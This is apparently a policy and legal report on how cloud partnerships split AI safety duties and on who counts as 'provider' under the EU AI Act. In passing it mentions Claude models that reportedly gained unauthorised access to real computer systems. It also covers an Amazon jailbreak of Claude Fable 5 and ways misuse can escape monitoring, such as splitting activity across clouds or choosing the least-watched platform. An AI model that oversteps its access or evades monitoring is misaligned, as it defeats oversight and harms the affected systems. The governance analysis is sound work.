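By the same reasoning, Microsoft might have created a merger in November 2023 if most of OpenAI's staff had accepted its offer of jobs. OpenAI's board would have kept a legally independent company, but Microsoft would have acquired what UK law regards as the business.

When the CMA assessed the Inflection deal, it also counted OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT, as part of Microsoft's activities, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Six months later it ruled that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The two positions are consistent, since the first required only material influence, but quoting a ruling on "control" without saying what the authority was deciding can mislead readers.

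### Germany and the European Union

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, saw the facts much as the CMA did. In *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, published two days before OpenAI dismissed Altman, it assumed that Microsoft had gained "material competitive influence" over OpenAI by 2019, or by 2021 at the latest. German law doesn't require control, so this influence was enough to count as a merger. But the companies did not have to notify the authority, because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany until 2023 and Microsoft's influence had not deepened since then. The authority said it would look again if Microsoft's influence grew.

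The Bundeskartellamt also came close to reviewing the Inflection deal. Its *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) calls the deal a de facto takeover, but the agency could not act because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, can treat a partnership as a merger only if one partner gains a controlling influence over the other. The Commission's competition chief at the time, Vestager (2024), said in *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI* that the Commission had closely examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Seven EU countries asked the Commission to review the Inflection deal too, but they withdrew their requests after a court ruled in another case that the Commission had been accepting such requests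 too broadly.

The campaign group ARTICLE 19 disagreed with the Commission's view of OpenAI. It argued that the events of November 2023, together with Microsoft's exclusive rights, strongly suggested "decisive influence", the EU's term for control. The CMA later found that Microsoft had little contact with the board and that other people organised much of the pressure, which weakens the argument from the November events. The argument from exclusive rights is also weaker now than it was in 2023.

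After ending its merger review, the Commission turned to the EU's antitrust rules, which deal with abusive behaviour and don't require a merger, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*. Fortune (2024) reported that the Commission was asking Microsoft's rivals whether the exclusivity clauses harmed competition.

### Inquiries since then

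As of June 2026, the CMA's public case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), listed nothing after the full text of the March 2025 decision. The decision therefore predates Microsoft's 27% shareholding in OpenAI and the end of its exclusive rights. Ordinary shares may give Microsoft more influence as an investor, but OpenAI's freedom to use other clouds gives Microsoft less influence as a supplier. A new investigation could still find material influence, but on mostly different grounds.

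In the United States, the FTC published its staff's study of the partnerships in January 2025 without ruling on who controlled whom. Its later inquiry is about safety. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency had opened an investigation earlier in the year covering OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of AI safety incidents, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

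Developers are a sensible place to start, but they can only hand over the records they have. In the hypothetical invoice fraud case, a subpoena to Alder would have missed Basalt's usage logs.

### Commercial policy and safety

The merger rulings have some bearing on safety. Product release dates are part of a company's commercial policy, so the CMA's decision is evidence that in March 2025 Microsoft could not simply order OpenAI to release a model or hold one back. OpenAI's statement that it alone decided how much to spend on safety work also suggests that Microsoft lacked this kind of control, but the statement comes from OpenAI's first account, which OpenAI later revised in other respects.

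Microsoft could still have affected safety without giving any orders. A developer short of computing power may have to choose between serving customers and running more safety tests, and its supplier helps decide how much it gets. The CMA had no reason to investigate this, because it was asking whether Microsoft's influence might harm competition.

The CMA also did not ask what a cloud company can do with its own services. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's models and put them in its own products, such as Copilot. Even if Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy, it could still choose what to release under its own name. A cloud company can also choose which customers to accept on its platform.

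The legal tests differ as well. California's frontier AI law, for example, defines affiliates by whether one company controls another, but it doesn't adopt the CMA's definitions or findings. A company could have material influence under UK merger law without being an affiliate in California.

A cloud company can have some power over safety even if a competition authority finds that it has little or no influence over the developer. The CMA ruled that Google had no material influence over Anthropic, but Google's engineers can switch off the machines when Claude runs in Google's data centres.

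## Which company is able to carry out each safety task?

Switching off the machines in Google's data centres would stop Claude there, but it would also stop every honest customer's work there without making the model any safer. Most safety work is more specific. Someone has to test a model before release, decide whether to release it, protect the weights, watch for misuse, report serious incidents and sometimes restrict or withdraw the model. Each task needs particular access, such as to the unreleased model, the machines or the prompts (customers' requests). The partners have different kinds of access, and the split can vary between two platforms that sell the same model.

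### Testing before release

Testing what an unreleased model could do if somebody got around its safeguards requires a lot of computing power and access to the model, preferably to a version without those safeguards. The developer has both. A cloud company has the computing power, but usually gets the model before release only if the developer agrees or the contract requires it.

Microsoft tests customized versions of OpenAI's models that OpenAI can't test itself. Customers of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, can fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own data. According to Microsoft, an automated evaluation then checks the altered model for harmful answers and classes it as deployable or not. OpenAI has no access to the customer's data and never sees the altered model, so Microsoft's evaluation may be the only check on it.

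Amazon has shown that a cloud partner can find problems in a frontier model too. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos has fewer and is available only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

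Anthropic then found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the researchers had only got the model to do routine defensive work. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but it named the models it compared, including three from other developers, so others can repeat the test. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time.

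The US government learned of Amazon's findings within three days of the release. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether Amazon's researchers had access to the model before the release. If they didn't, earlier access might have spared both companies much trouble.

Tests by the developer alone can also miss how a model behaves on a partner's platform. A model in Foundry may run behind Microsoft's content filters, which the customer can adjust. Someone would have to test the model with those filters too, and the developer can do so only with the partner's help.

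### Deciding on release

Releasing a model takes a working copy, machines to run it on and a way to reach customers. The developer normally controls the copy, and the cloud company can only choose whether to list the model. Microsoft is an exception because its licence lets it put OpenAI's models into its own products.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), Microsoft explained that the companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its later use in products. The review included a search for what the model could do. The process dated from 2021, and Microsoft said that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through it.

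One reported episode suggests that the board, despite its duty to review models, lacked the power in practice to stop a release. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in 2022 on users of its Bing search engine in India without their knowledge. It reportedly did so against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance.

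The New Yorker drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, which is a reason to take the story seriously. The documents include memos by Dario Amodei, but he left OpenAI before 2022, so they are probably not the evidence for this episode. The story fits Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4, since the review could have come after the test.

If the report is right, OpenAI, the developer, was the more cautious partner but couldn't stop the release, because Microsoft already had the model, the machines and the users. The board may have given OpenAI some formal authority over the test, but Microsoft controlled it in practice.

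It is unclear whether the joint board of OpenAI and Microsoft still operates. Even if it does, it matters less than it did in 2023, because OpenAI now also sells its models through Amazon and Google, and the board has no obvious authority over either company.

### Securing the weights

Encryption protects a model's weights in storage, but somebody has to supply the key to decrypt them before the model can run. Some newer chips keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor, which limits what the host's staff can reach. The developer still has to trust the hardware and the people who set it up.

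A developer that keeps its weights in another company's data centres relies on that company to guard the building, vet its staff and control who can log in to which machine. The developer may also be unable to check this work. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, puts each developer's models on Bedrock in a separate account that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. This keeps customers' prompts away from the developer, but it also prevents Anthropic from logging in to inspect the account where Claude runs.

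Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set stricter standards for more dangerous models, led to a public argument about this question in 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company was applying one of these standards, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4, released that May. ASL-3 was meant to make the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal.

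About a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed ASL-3 so that it no longer required protection against theft by "sophisticated insiders". The policy defined these as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic called the change minor. A critic replied that outsiders couldn't tell how minor it was without knowing how many employees could get such access.

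In a later exchange, another critic argued that "insiders" naturally meant Anthropic's own employees. On that reading, staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft were outsiders, and Anthropic had still promised to protect the weights from them. The critic doubted that Anthropic could keep that promise if a cloud company's senior executives backed a theft, and concluded that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own policy.

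Anthropic replied that the policy did not cover this threat, and cited the May change. Data centre staff can have access to systems that process the weights, so they could count as sophisticated insiders even though Anthropic doesn't employ them. The critic objected that this interpretation excluded hundreds of people with interests of their own, and that someone reading the policy would be unlikely to realise this. The two sides also disagreed about whether a cloud executive would want to steal the weights and whether an attempt would succeed.

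Neither side offered evidence that anyone at a cloud company had tried; they disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. The critic read "insiders" more naturally, but Anthropic's definition depends on access and doesn't mention an employer. If Anthropic's reading is right, it promised nothing in its public policy about the people closest to the machines, and any such promise would have to be in its contracts with the cloud companies.

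The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy requires "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which set out its plans for security and other safety work. Anthropic describes the plans as public goals rather than "hard commitments". It will grade its own progress and publish reports on the risks of its models. A critic could still complain that a roadmap neglects cloud staff, but would now find it harder to show that Anthropic had broken a promise.

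The problem is partly different for OpenAI's weights because Microsoft has a contractual right to use them. Theft by Microsoft is therefore less of a concern, and OpenAI has more reason to worry about how well Microsoft protects its copy from everyone else.

### Detecting misuse

To detect misuse, a company needs to see prompts, often many at once. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a request in the hope that one will work. A system that checks each request and immediately deletes it can miss the pattern. Since June 2026, Anthropic has therefore required prompts and answers for its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, wherever customers use the models. Large companies with strict confidentiality rules disliked this requirement, and each cloud company has handled it differently.

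Before Claude Fable 5, model developers had never seen customers' prompts on Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted to use Fable 5 had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, whose staff might read some of them. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock had been valuable because it was a neutral party between customers and developers.

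AWS has since taken over the work. The sentence about transferring content to Anthropic was removed on 2 September, according to the *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the developers of some models still require human review as a condition of access, but AWS employees do the review and AWS sends the developer no prompts or answers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that, for Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, all traffic is stored for up to 30 days and humans may review anything that a classifier flags.

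Google's terms give the developer more scope to monitor use. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, customers of the most capable models agree that Google may store their prompts outside their own accounts for up to 30 days and have staff review them where necessary. A company that resells such a model must impose equivalent terms on its own customers, so the monitoring extends at least to them.

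Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* gives the details and, despite its title, also covers other developers' models. In August 2026 Google Cloud described only Google's automated tools for analysing the logs, but in the later version both Google and the developers analyse them. Customers who want Fable 5 must also agree to share their data with Anthropic, but Anthropic tells customers that the stored data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's tools run inside Google's systems, or one may be out of date.

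In one of Microsoft Foundry's two arrangements, Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself and does not share prompts with OpenAI. Microsoft's systems look for repeated signs of abuse and may select a sample of prompts for review, some of it by Microsoft employees. Approved customers can turn off prompt storage and human review, although automated checks may continue.

Anthropic, by contrast, runs Claude in Foundry. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that customers can have their prompts processed on Azure's infrastructure or Anthropic's, but Anthropic is the seller and operator either way. Even on Azure, automatic safeguards can send flagged material to Anthropic's safety staff, according to InfoQ (2026). The article quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry for this kind of reason.

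| Model and platform | Who keeps prompts | Who may read flagged prompts | What the developer receives | Who can cut off a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | AWS: all traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff | No prompts or answers | AWS |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | AWS: flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Automated systems only | No prompts or answers | AWS |
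| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google: all traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff | Data for abuse monitoring, with the customer's required consent | Google |
| OpenAI's advanced models on Google Cloud | Google: all traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff | Automated analysis of logs | Google |
| OpenAI's models in Foundry | Microsoft: a sample of suspicious traffic | Microsoft staff | No prompts or answers | Microsoft |
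| Claude Fable in Foundry | Anthropic: all traffic, 30 days | Anthropic staff | Everything, as operator | Anthropic, through its own enforcement; Microsoft controls the Azure account |

Some customers have negotiated exceptions, and the terms change often. ConductAtlas recorded 13 material changes to AWS's terms in 115 days.

On Bedrock, Anthropic can insist on a review but can't see what the reviewers find in the prompts. AWS's staff can see the prompts, but they didn't build the model and may not recognise a new way of attacking it. Foundry instead gives one company both the prompts and the knowledge of the model, but customers lose the confidentiality they wanted from a cloud platform.

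A fraudster can also spread the work across platforms. Suppose Alder's model, from the invoice case, is on three clouds, and each host investigates any account that writes 2,000 similar invoices. A fraudster who writes 1,000 on each cloud triggers no investigation, although the total is 3,000. Alder could add up the numbers, but only if each host sent it the logs or at least a count.

Customers may soon keep more of these logs themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a plan, announced in September 2026 after discussions with more than 100 companies, that lets a customer keep the data in its own cloud account while Anthropic's automated systems search it for serious misuse. The warnings go to the customer, whose staff investigate. This would help a bank dealing with a stolen password, since the bank wants to catch the thief. The arrangement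 is much weaker if the customer's management is complicit in the misuse, so its effectiveness depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic and the cloud providers choose who can join. Until the end of 2026, eligible Bedrock customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without having their prompts stored, although Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check their requests.

Microsoft has had the same worry about its own data. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* reports that the company limited its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule, although it sells Fable to customers.

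### What a compute supplier can observe

A company that only rents out machines sees much less than one that runs a model platform. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), an early account of how such a company could still help regulators, proposed four roles for compute suppliers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing, and enforcing rules.

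Heim and colleagues argued that suppliers can do much of this without reading anything confidential. A supplier already knows how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and roughly how hard the chips are working. It can use this to estimate how much computation a job has used and whether the job is large-scale training or running a finished model.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips from a cloud supplier for 90 days, and each chip performs 400 trillion calculations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. Laws often identify frontier models by the number of calculations used to train them, so the supplier could tell a regulator that the customer may have trained one. It couldn't say what the model had learned or whether anyone had tested it. If the customer had divided the job equally among three suppliers, each would have seen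 only about 10²⁵ calculations.

Heim and Egan compared renting chips with exporting them in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*. A government can control where an exported chip first goes but has no direct control over who gets it next, whereas a cloud company can keep restricting access by country for as long as it rents the chip out. Heim and Egan also recommended identity checks on customers, like those banks carry out, so that the cloud company knows who is using its chips.

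Both papers built on a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The technical argument doesn't depend on the order, but revoking it removed the expected legal reason for suppliers to collect this information in the United States.

Later work has been more concerned with the limits. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) points out that cloud companies encrypt customers' data and promise to keep it confidential. A government that wanted to know what a job was for, which billing records don't show, might have to make the companies read the data or build a way to decrypt it. Lu argues that this raises serious problems under the US Constitution's protections for privacy and speech. These objections are strongest against government orders and don't apply in the same way to Google's addendum, where the customer agrees to monitoring in order to use the model.

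The same company can be in either position, depending on the service it provides. When Anthropic trains a model in Amazon's data centres, Amazon is mainly in the position that Heim and colleagues describe. When Amazon sells that model on Bedrock, it can store every prompt and have employees read the suspicious ones.

### Reporting incidents

To report an incident, a company has to notice it, have records of what happened, and understand the model well enough to judge how serious it is. A developer can usually judge the seriousness, but the host often has the records.

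In June 2026 Amazon found a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, and Anthropic assessed it. The government acted before the two companies had publicly agreed on how serious it was. Anthropic has not explained how the government learned of Amazon's report. It later argued that the industry had no common way to rate jailbreaks.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. The proposal rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would rate low on the first two criteria. A shared scale would help the companies compare findings, but each would still have a commercial reason to rate its own model's problems as minor.

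Anthropic has also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. On Bedrock that promise depends partly on AWS, because Anthropic doesn't receive the prompts. AWS could describe a new technique without handing over any customer's data, but its public documentation doesn't commit it to doing so. AWS takes responsibility for responding to security incidents in the Bedrock service itself, according to its *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*. It may also report images of child sexual abuse to the authorities.

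Some incidents do not involve a dishonest customer. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. To reconstruct such a case, an investigator needs a record of each step the model took. That record may not exist if the model was running on a partner's platform for a customer who stored nothing.

### Restricting or withdrawing a model

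Withdrawing a model from everyone requires control over every place where it runs. A developer that has published its model's weights can't withdraw the model, but the developer of a closed model can if its partners cooperate.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users three days after releasing them. The US Commerce Department had barred it from giving any foreign national access, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Fortune reported that the ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic also asked AWS to revoke access, and AWS announced the request the same day. Older Claude models remained available.

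The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added the new classifier. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and said the three clouds would follow as quickly as possible.

The shutdown is good evidence that a developer can quickly remove a model from a partner's platform in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that a developer could do so if the partner objected, because AWS had little reason to resist a request that followed a government order. OpenAI might have more trouble withdrawing a model that Microsoft considered safe, because Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and the published terms don't make clear who would win such a dispute.

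Restricting one customer is easier, and the platform usually does it. AWS, Google and Microsoft can all suspend customers who break their rules. Identity checks might also have allowed a somewhat narrower response to the June order, but a cloud company may know that its customer is a bank in Ohio without knowing the nationality of the employee using the model.

A compute supplier's control over the hardware is least useful here. Amazon could stop providing Anthropic with computing power, but that would also disrupt models that had raised no concern, and Claude would still be running on Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

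### Safety policies for models that another company hosts

A developer's safety policy applies in a partner's data centre only if the partner agrees to carry it out. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that its policies on storage and access "follow the model" onto Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry. In practice, each cloud has its own version of these policies, with different rules on human review.

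The cloud companies also monitor models differently depending on who made them. AWS keeps all traffic for Fable 5 but only flagged traffic for OpenAI's closed models. Google logs every prompt to Anthropic's and OpenAI's most advanced models and lets its employees read the flagged ones. Google may also log prompts to Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version of its own model, but it keeps those logs in the customer's environment. By default, it also exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from human review of those prompts.

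The differences may reflect what each developer demanded or what each model can do. Either way, a customer who wants to avoid scrutiny can look for the combination of model and platform with the least monitoring.

The company that writes a policy isn't necessarily responsible everywhere the policy applies. In a June 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers who use Claude through Amazon or Google accept that Anthropic is not responsible for those platforms. AWS tells customers they are responsible for what they put into Bedrock and what they generate with it. These terms divide responsibility between each company and its customer, so they don't settle which partner has to act when both could.

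### Tasks and companies

The table shows what each company is able to do in practice. The law may put the duty somewhere else.

| Task | OpenAI and Anthropic | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Full access to their own models | Has the skills, as with Fable 5; right to early access undisclosed | Right to early access undisclosed | Licence to OpenAI's models; evaluates versions that customers fine-tune |
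| Decide on release | Decide for their own services and most partners | Can decline to list a model | Can decline to list a model | Can release OpenAI's models in its own products; can decline to list Claude |
| Secure the weights | Protect their own copies; rely on hosts for the rest | Controls the accounts where models run on Bedrock | Guards its own data centres | Guards its own data centres and has a right to use OpenAI's weights |
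| Detect misuse | See their own services; Anthropic also sees Claude in Foundry; neither sees prompts on Bedrock | Sees Bedrock traffic, except where customers have zero retention | Sees logs for advanced models; developers help analyse them | Sees OpenAI traffic in Foundry; Anthropic handles Claude |
| Report incidents | Can judge how serious an incident is, but may lack records | Has Bedrock's records | Has its platform's records | Has records for OpenAI's models in Foundry |
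| Restrict or withdraw | Can withdraw a model everywhere if partners cooperate; OpenAI's power over Microsoft's copy is unclear | Can suspend customers or remove a model from Bedrock | Can suspend customers or remove a model from its platform | Can suspend customers or remove a model from Foundry and its own products |

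## Who is the "provider" under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts nearly all the legal duties for a model on one company, called the provider, even if several companies share the work of testing, guarding and monitoring the model. A company anywhere in the world can be a provider if it supplies a model in the EU, so the definition matters to American developers and their cloud partners.

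Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as first making the model available in the EU. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying it commercially "for distribution or use". An EU law called the Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026 but left these three definitions unchanged, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

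Supplying a model for distribution counts as placing it on the market, even if the developer supplies it to a reseller. Suppose Alder, the developer in the invoice case, gives its model to Basalt in March to sell to European businesses, and opens its own European API in June. Alder placed the model on the market in March. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's promise to ship its products first on Azure doesn't make Microsoft the provider.

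The definition doesn't mention shares, board seats or influence. Even if a competition authority found that a cloud company controlled a developer, the developer would still be the provider of the models it made and sold under its own name.

### Thresholds and duties

A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks competently. The European Commission enforces this part of the Act. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations (individual calculations) to train and can generate language, or make images or video from text. Some models that don't meet these criteria still count as general-purpose, and some that meet them don't. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, because it can do only one thing.

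According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the model into their products, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training material. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Providers of some free, open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

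Article 55 applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most advanced models and could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" from attack.

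The two thresholds have different legal weight because the 10²⁵ figure is in the Act itself, while the 10²³ figure appears only in the guidelines. A provider that objects to being placed in the higher class must produce evidence and still carry out the duties while the Commission considers the objection. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. Since developers reserve computing capacity long in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate their total before the main training run begins. The customer in the earlier example, with its 10,000 rented chips, used about three times the threshold. Its cloud supplier could know this too, but the Act requires only the provider to tell the Commission.

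The duty to protect physical infrastructure is poorly suited to cloud partnerships. Anthropic has this duty for Claude, but it can comply only if its contracts require its cloud partners to secure the machines properly.

### The Commission's examples

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that ignores them takes a risk. In May 2026, the Commission's page for the guidelines still offered only the July 2025 version.

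If a company has another company develop a model on its behalf and then places that model on the market, the first company is the provider. If a developer uploads its model to an online repository hosted by another company, the developer, not the host, is the provider. If a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, though it might be the consortium itself.

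Suppose Basalt pays Alder $200 million to train a model to Basalt's specifications, then sells the model as Basalt One. Basalt is the provider, although only Alder knows exactly what went into the training. Basalt would have to get that information through its contract with Alder.

The guidelines don't specify how closely an investor must be involved before it "has" a model developed. Microsoft paid for much of OpenAI's work and got broad rights to the results, which somewhat resembles commissioning the models. However, the CMA found that OpenAI decided which models to develop, and OpenAI sells them under its own name. Microsoft is better seen as having financed a developer than as having commissioned a product, but no court has ruled on how to distinguish the two.

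A developer can place a model on the market through, for example, an API, a cloud service, a chatbot, a mobile app or a copy on a customer's own servers, so keeping the weights private and selling only the model's outputs doesn't exempt it from the Act. Even internal use counts if it is essential to a service for other people or affects people's rights.

Suppose Alder, in California, supplies its model to Cobalt, in Texas, and Cobalt builds it into an accounts assistant that it sells in France. The Commission considers the model to be on the EU market once Cobalt's product is there. It treats Alder as the model's provider, even though Alder sold nothing in Europe. Alder can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally ruling out use of the model in the EU, including in products meant for the EU market. If Cobalt then sells in France anyway, Cobalt becomes the model's provider.

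That last result is hard to reconcile with Article 3(3). Cobalt neither developed the model nor had it developed, and it may know nothing about the training data it would have to summarise publicly. The Commission has a practical reason for its reading, since otherwise nobody would owe the duties for a model that Europeans were using. A court might still follow the Act's wording instead. The guidelines also cover only a company that builds the model into a system, not a cloud company that sells the model on its own in Europe against the developer's wishes.

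A developer could in theory use such an exclusion to leave its partner with the duties, but OpenAI and Anthropic can't do so for models they already sell in Europe themselves.

### When a partner modifies the model

A cloud partner with access to the weights may train a model further. The Commission considers a company that does this the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes how general, capable or risky the model is. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third as much computation as the original training.

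Suppose training the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁵, so a partner that adds 2.5 × 10²⁵ would exceed it. With the 10,000 chips from the earlier example, reaching the threshold would take about two months, far longer than ordinary fine-tuning takes. The Commission thinks few modifications are this large today.

If the partner can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a lower threshold applies. For a model with systemic risk, this threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The partner that added 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then have used more than four times the threshold.

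| Partner adds | Original figure (6 × 10²⁵) | Line | Provider of the modified model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Known or can be estimated | 2 × 10²⁵ | Probably not |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Known or can be estimated | 2 × 10²⁵ | Probably |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Unknown and can't be estimated | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Probably |

For any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the fallback threshold is lower than the actual one, so a partner never benefits from not knowing how much computing the original training used. A partner that supplied the computers for that training has an advantage because it can estimate the total from its own records of chip use, a method the guidelines accept. A company without such records could do the same work on the same model and become a provider because the developer kept the figure secret.

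A partner that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The partner must then notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties for the modified model. The developer presumably remains the provider of the original.

The table includes "probably" because the real test is whether the model has changed significantly. Someone could use a tiny fraction of the original computation to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the result might be much riskier. Under the wording of the guidelines, the Commission could treat that person as a provider. The FAQ, however, presents the one-third figure as decisive. A company planning a small but dangerous modification would be unwise to rely on the FAQ.

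It may also be unclear who modified the model. Under footnote 12 of the guidelines, this needs a case-by-case assessment in which control over the weights "may be" an important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. When customers fine-tune OpenAI's models in Microsoft's Foundry, Microsoft holds the weights, which makes it a stronger candidate than the customer to be considered the modifier. This is an inference from one tentatively worded footnote, and it would matter only if the modification were big enough to create a new provider.

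The Commission counts work that a partner does on the developer's behalf as part of the original model's development, so Amazon's engineers could help Anthropic train Claude without Amazon becoming a provider.

### Three kinds of partnership

When Amazon sells Claude on Bedrock under the name Claude, Anthropic is the provider because it developed the model and markets it under its own trademark. The guidelines list cloud services among the ways of placing a model on the market.

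When Amazon sells only access to a model, it is not a "distributor" under the Act, although it distributes the model in the ordinary sense. Distributors have their own duties under the Act, but Article 3(7) limits the category to companies that make AI *systems* available. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot, while a model is the component inside it. If Amazon combined Claude with other software into a finished assistant, it might become the provider of that system, but the boundary between a system and a model with some tools attached isn't sharp.

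Microsoft sells Copilot under its own brand and has used OpenAI's models in it. Under the guidelines, a developer that supplies its model to another company in the EU remains the model's provider, and the company selling the finished product may be the provider of the system. OpenAI would then have the duties in Articles 53 to 55, while Microsoft would have the duties of a system provider, such as making sure people know they are talking to an AI.

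If Microsoft sold OpenAI's model as a standalone product under a Microsoft name, the provider would have to be inferred. OpenAI would have developed the model and Microsoft would have put its trademark on it, so neither would perfectly fit the definition in Article 3(3). The Commission would probably still consider OpenAI the provider, because it treats a developer's first supply of a model to another company as placing it on the market.

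A jointly developed model is the least certain case. The consortium example suggests looking for a coordinator, but two companies that train a model together may not have one. If only one of them sells the model under its own name, that company is probably the provider. If both names are on it, both companies might be providers, since the definition doesn't limit the number to one. The partners could name a provider in their contract, which would be useful evidence, but the Commission would still look at what each company did. Designing a chip together, as Anthropic and Amazon do, probably isn't joint development of the models that run on it.

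### Companies that only supply computing

Article 2 lists the companies to which the Act applies, including providers, deployers (companies that use an AI system in their work), importers and distributors of systems, and manufacturers that put AI systems in their products. A company that only rents out data centres is not on the list, so it has no duty under the Act to test the model, report incidents or find out what its customer is training. Other EU law, notably the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, does require cloud companies to secure their own networks and report serious attacks on them.

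Article 25, on responsibilities along the value chain, comes closest to covering a compute supplier. It mainly concerns high-risk AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants. A company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If Cobalt turned its accounts assistant into a tool for choosing between job applicants, it would take on a provider's duties for that tool.

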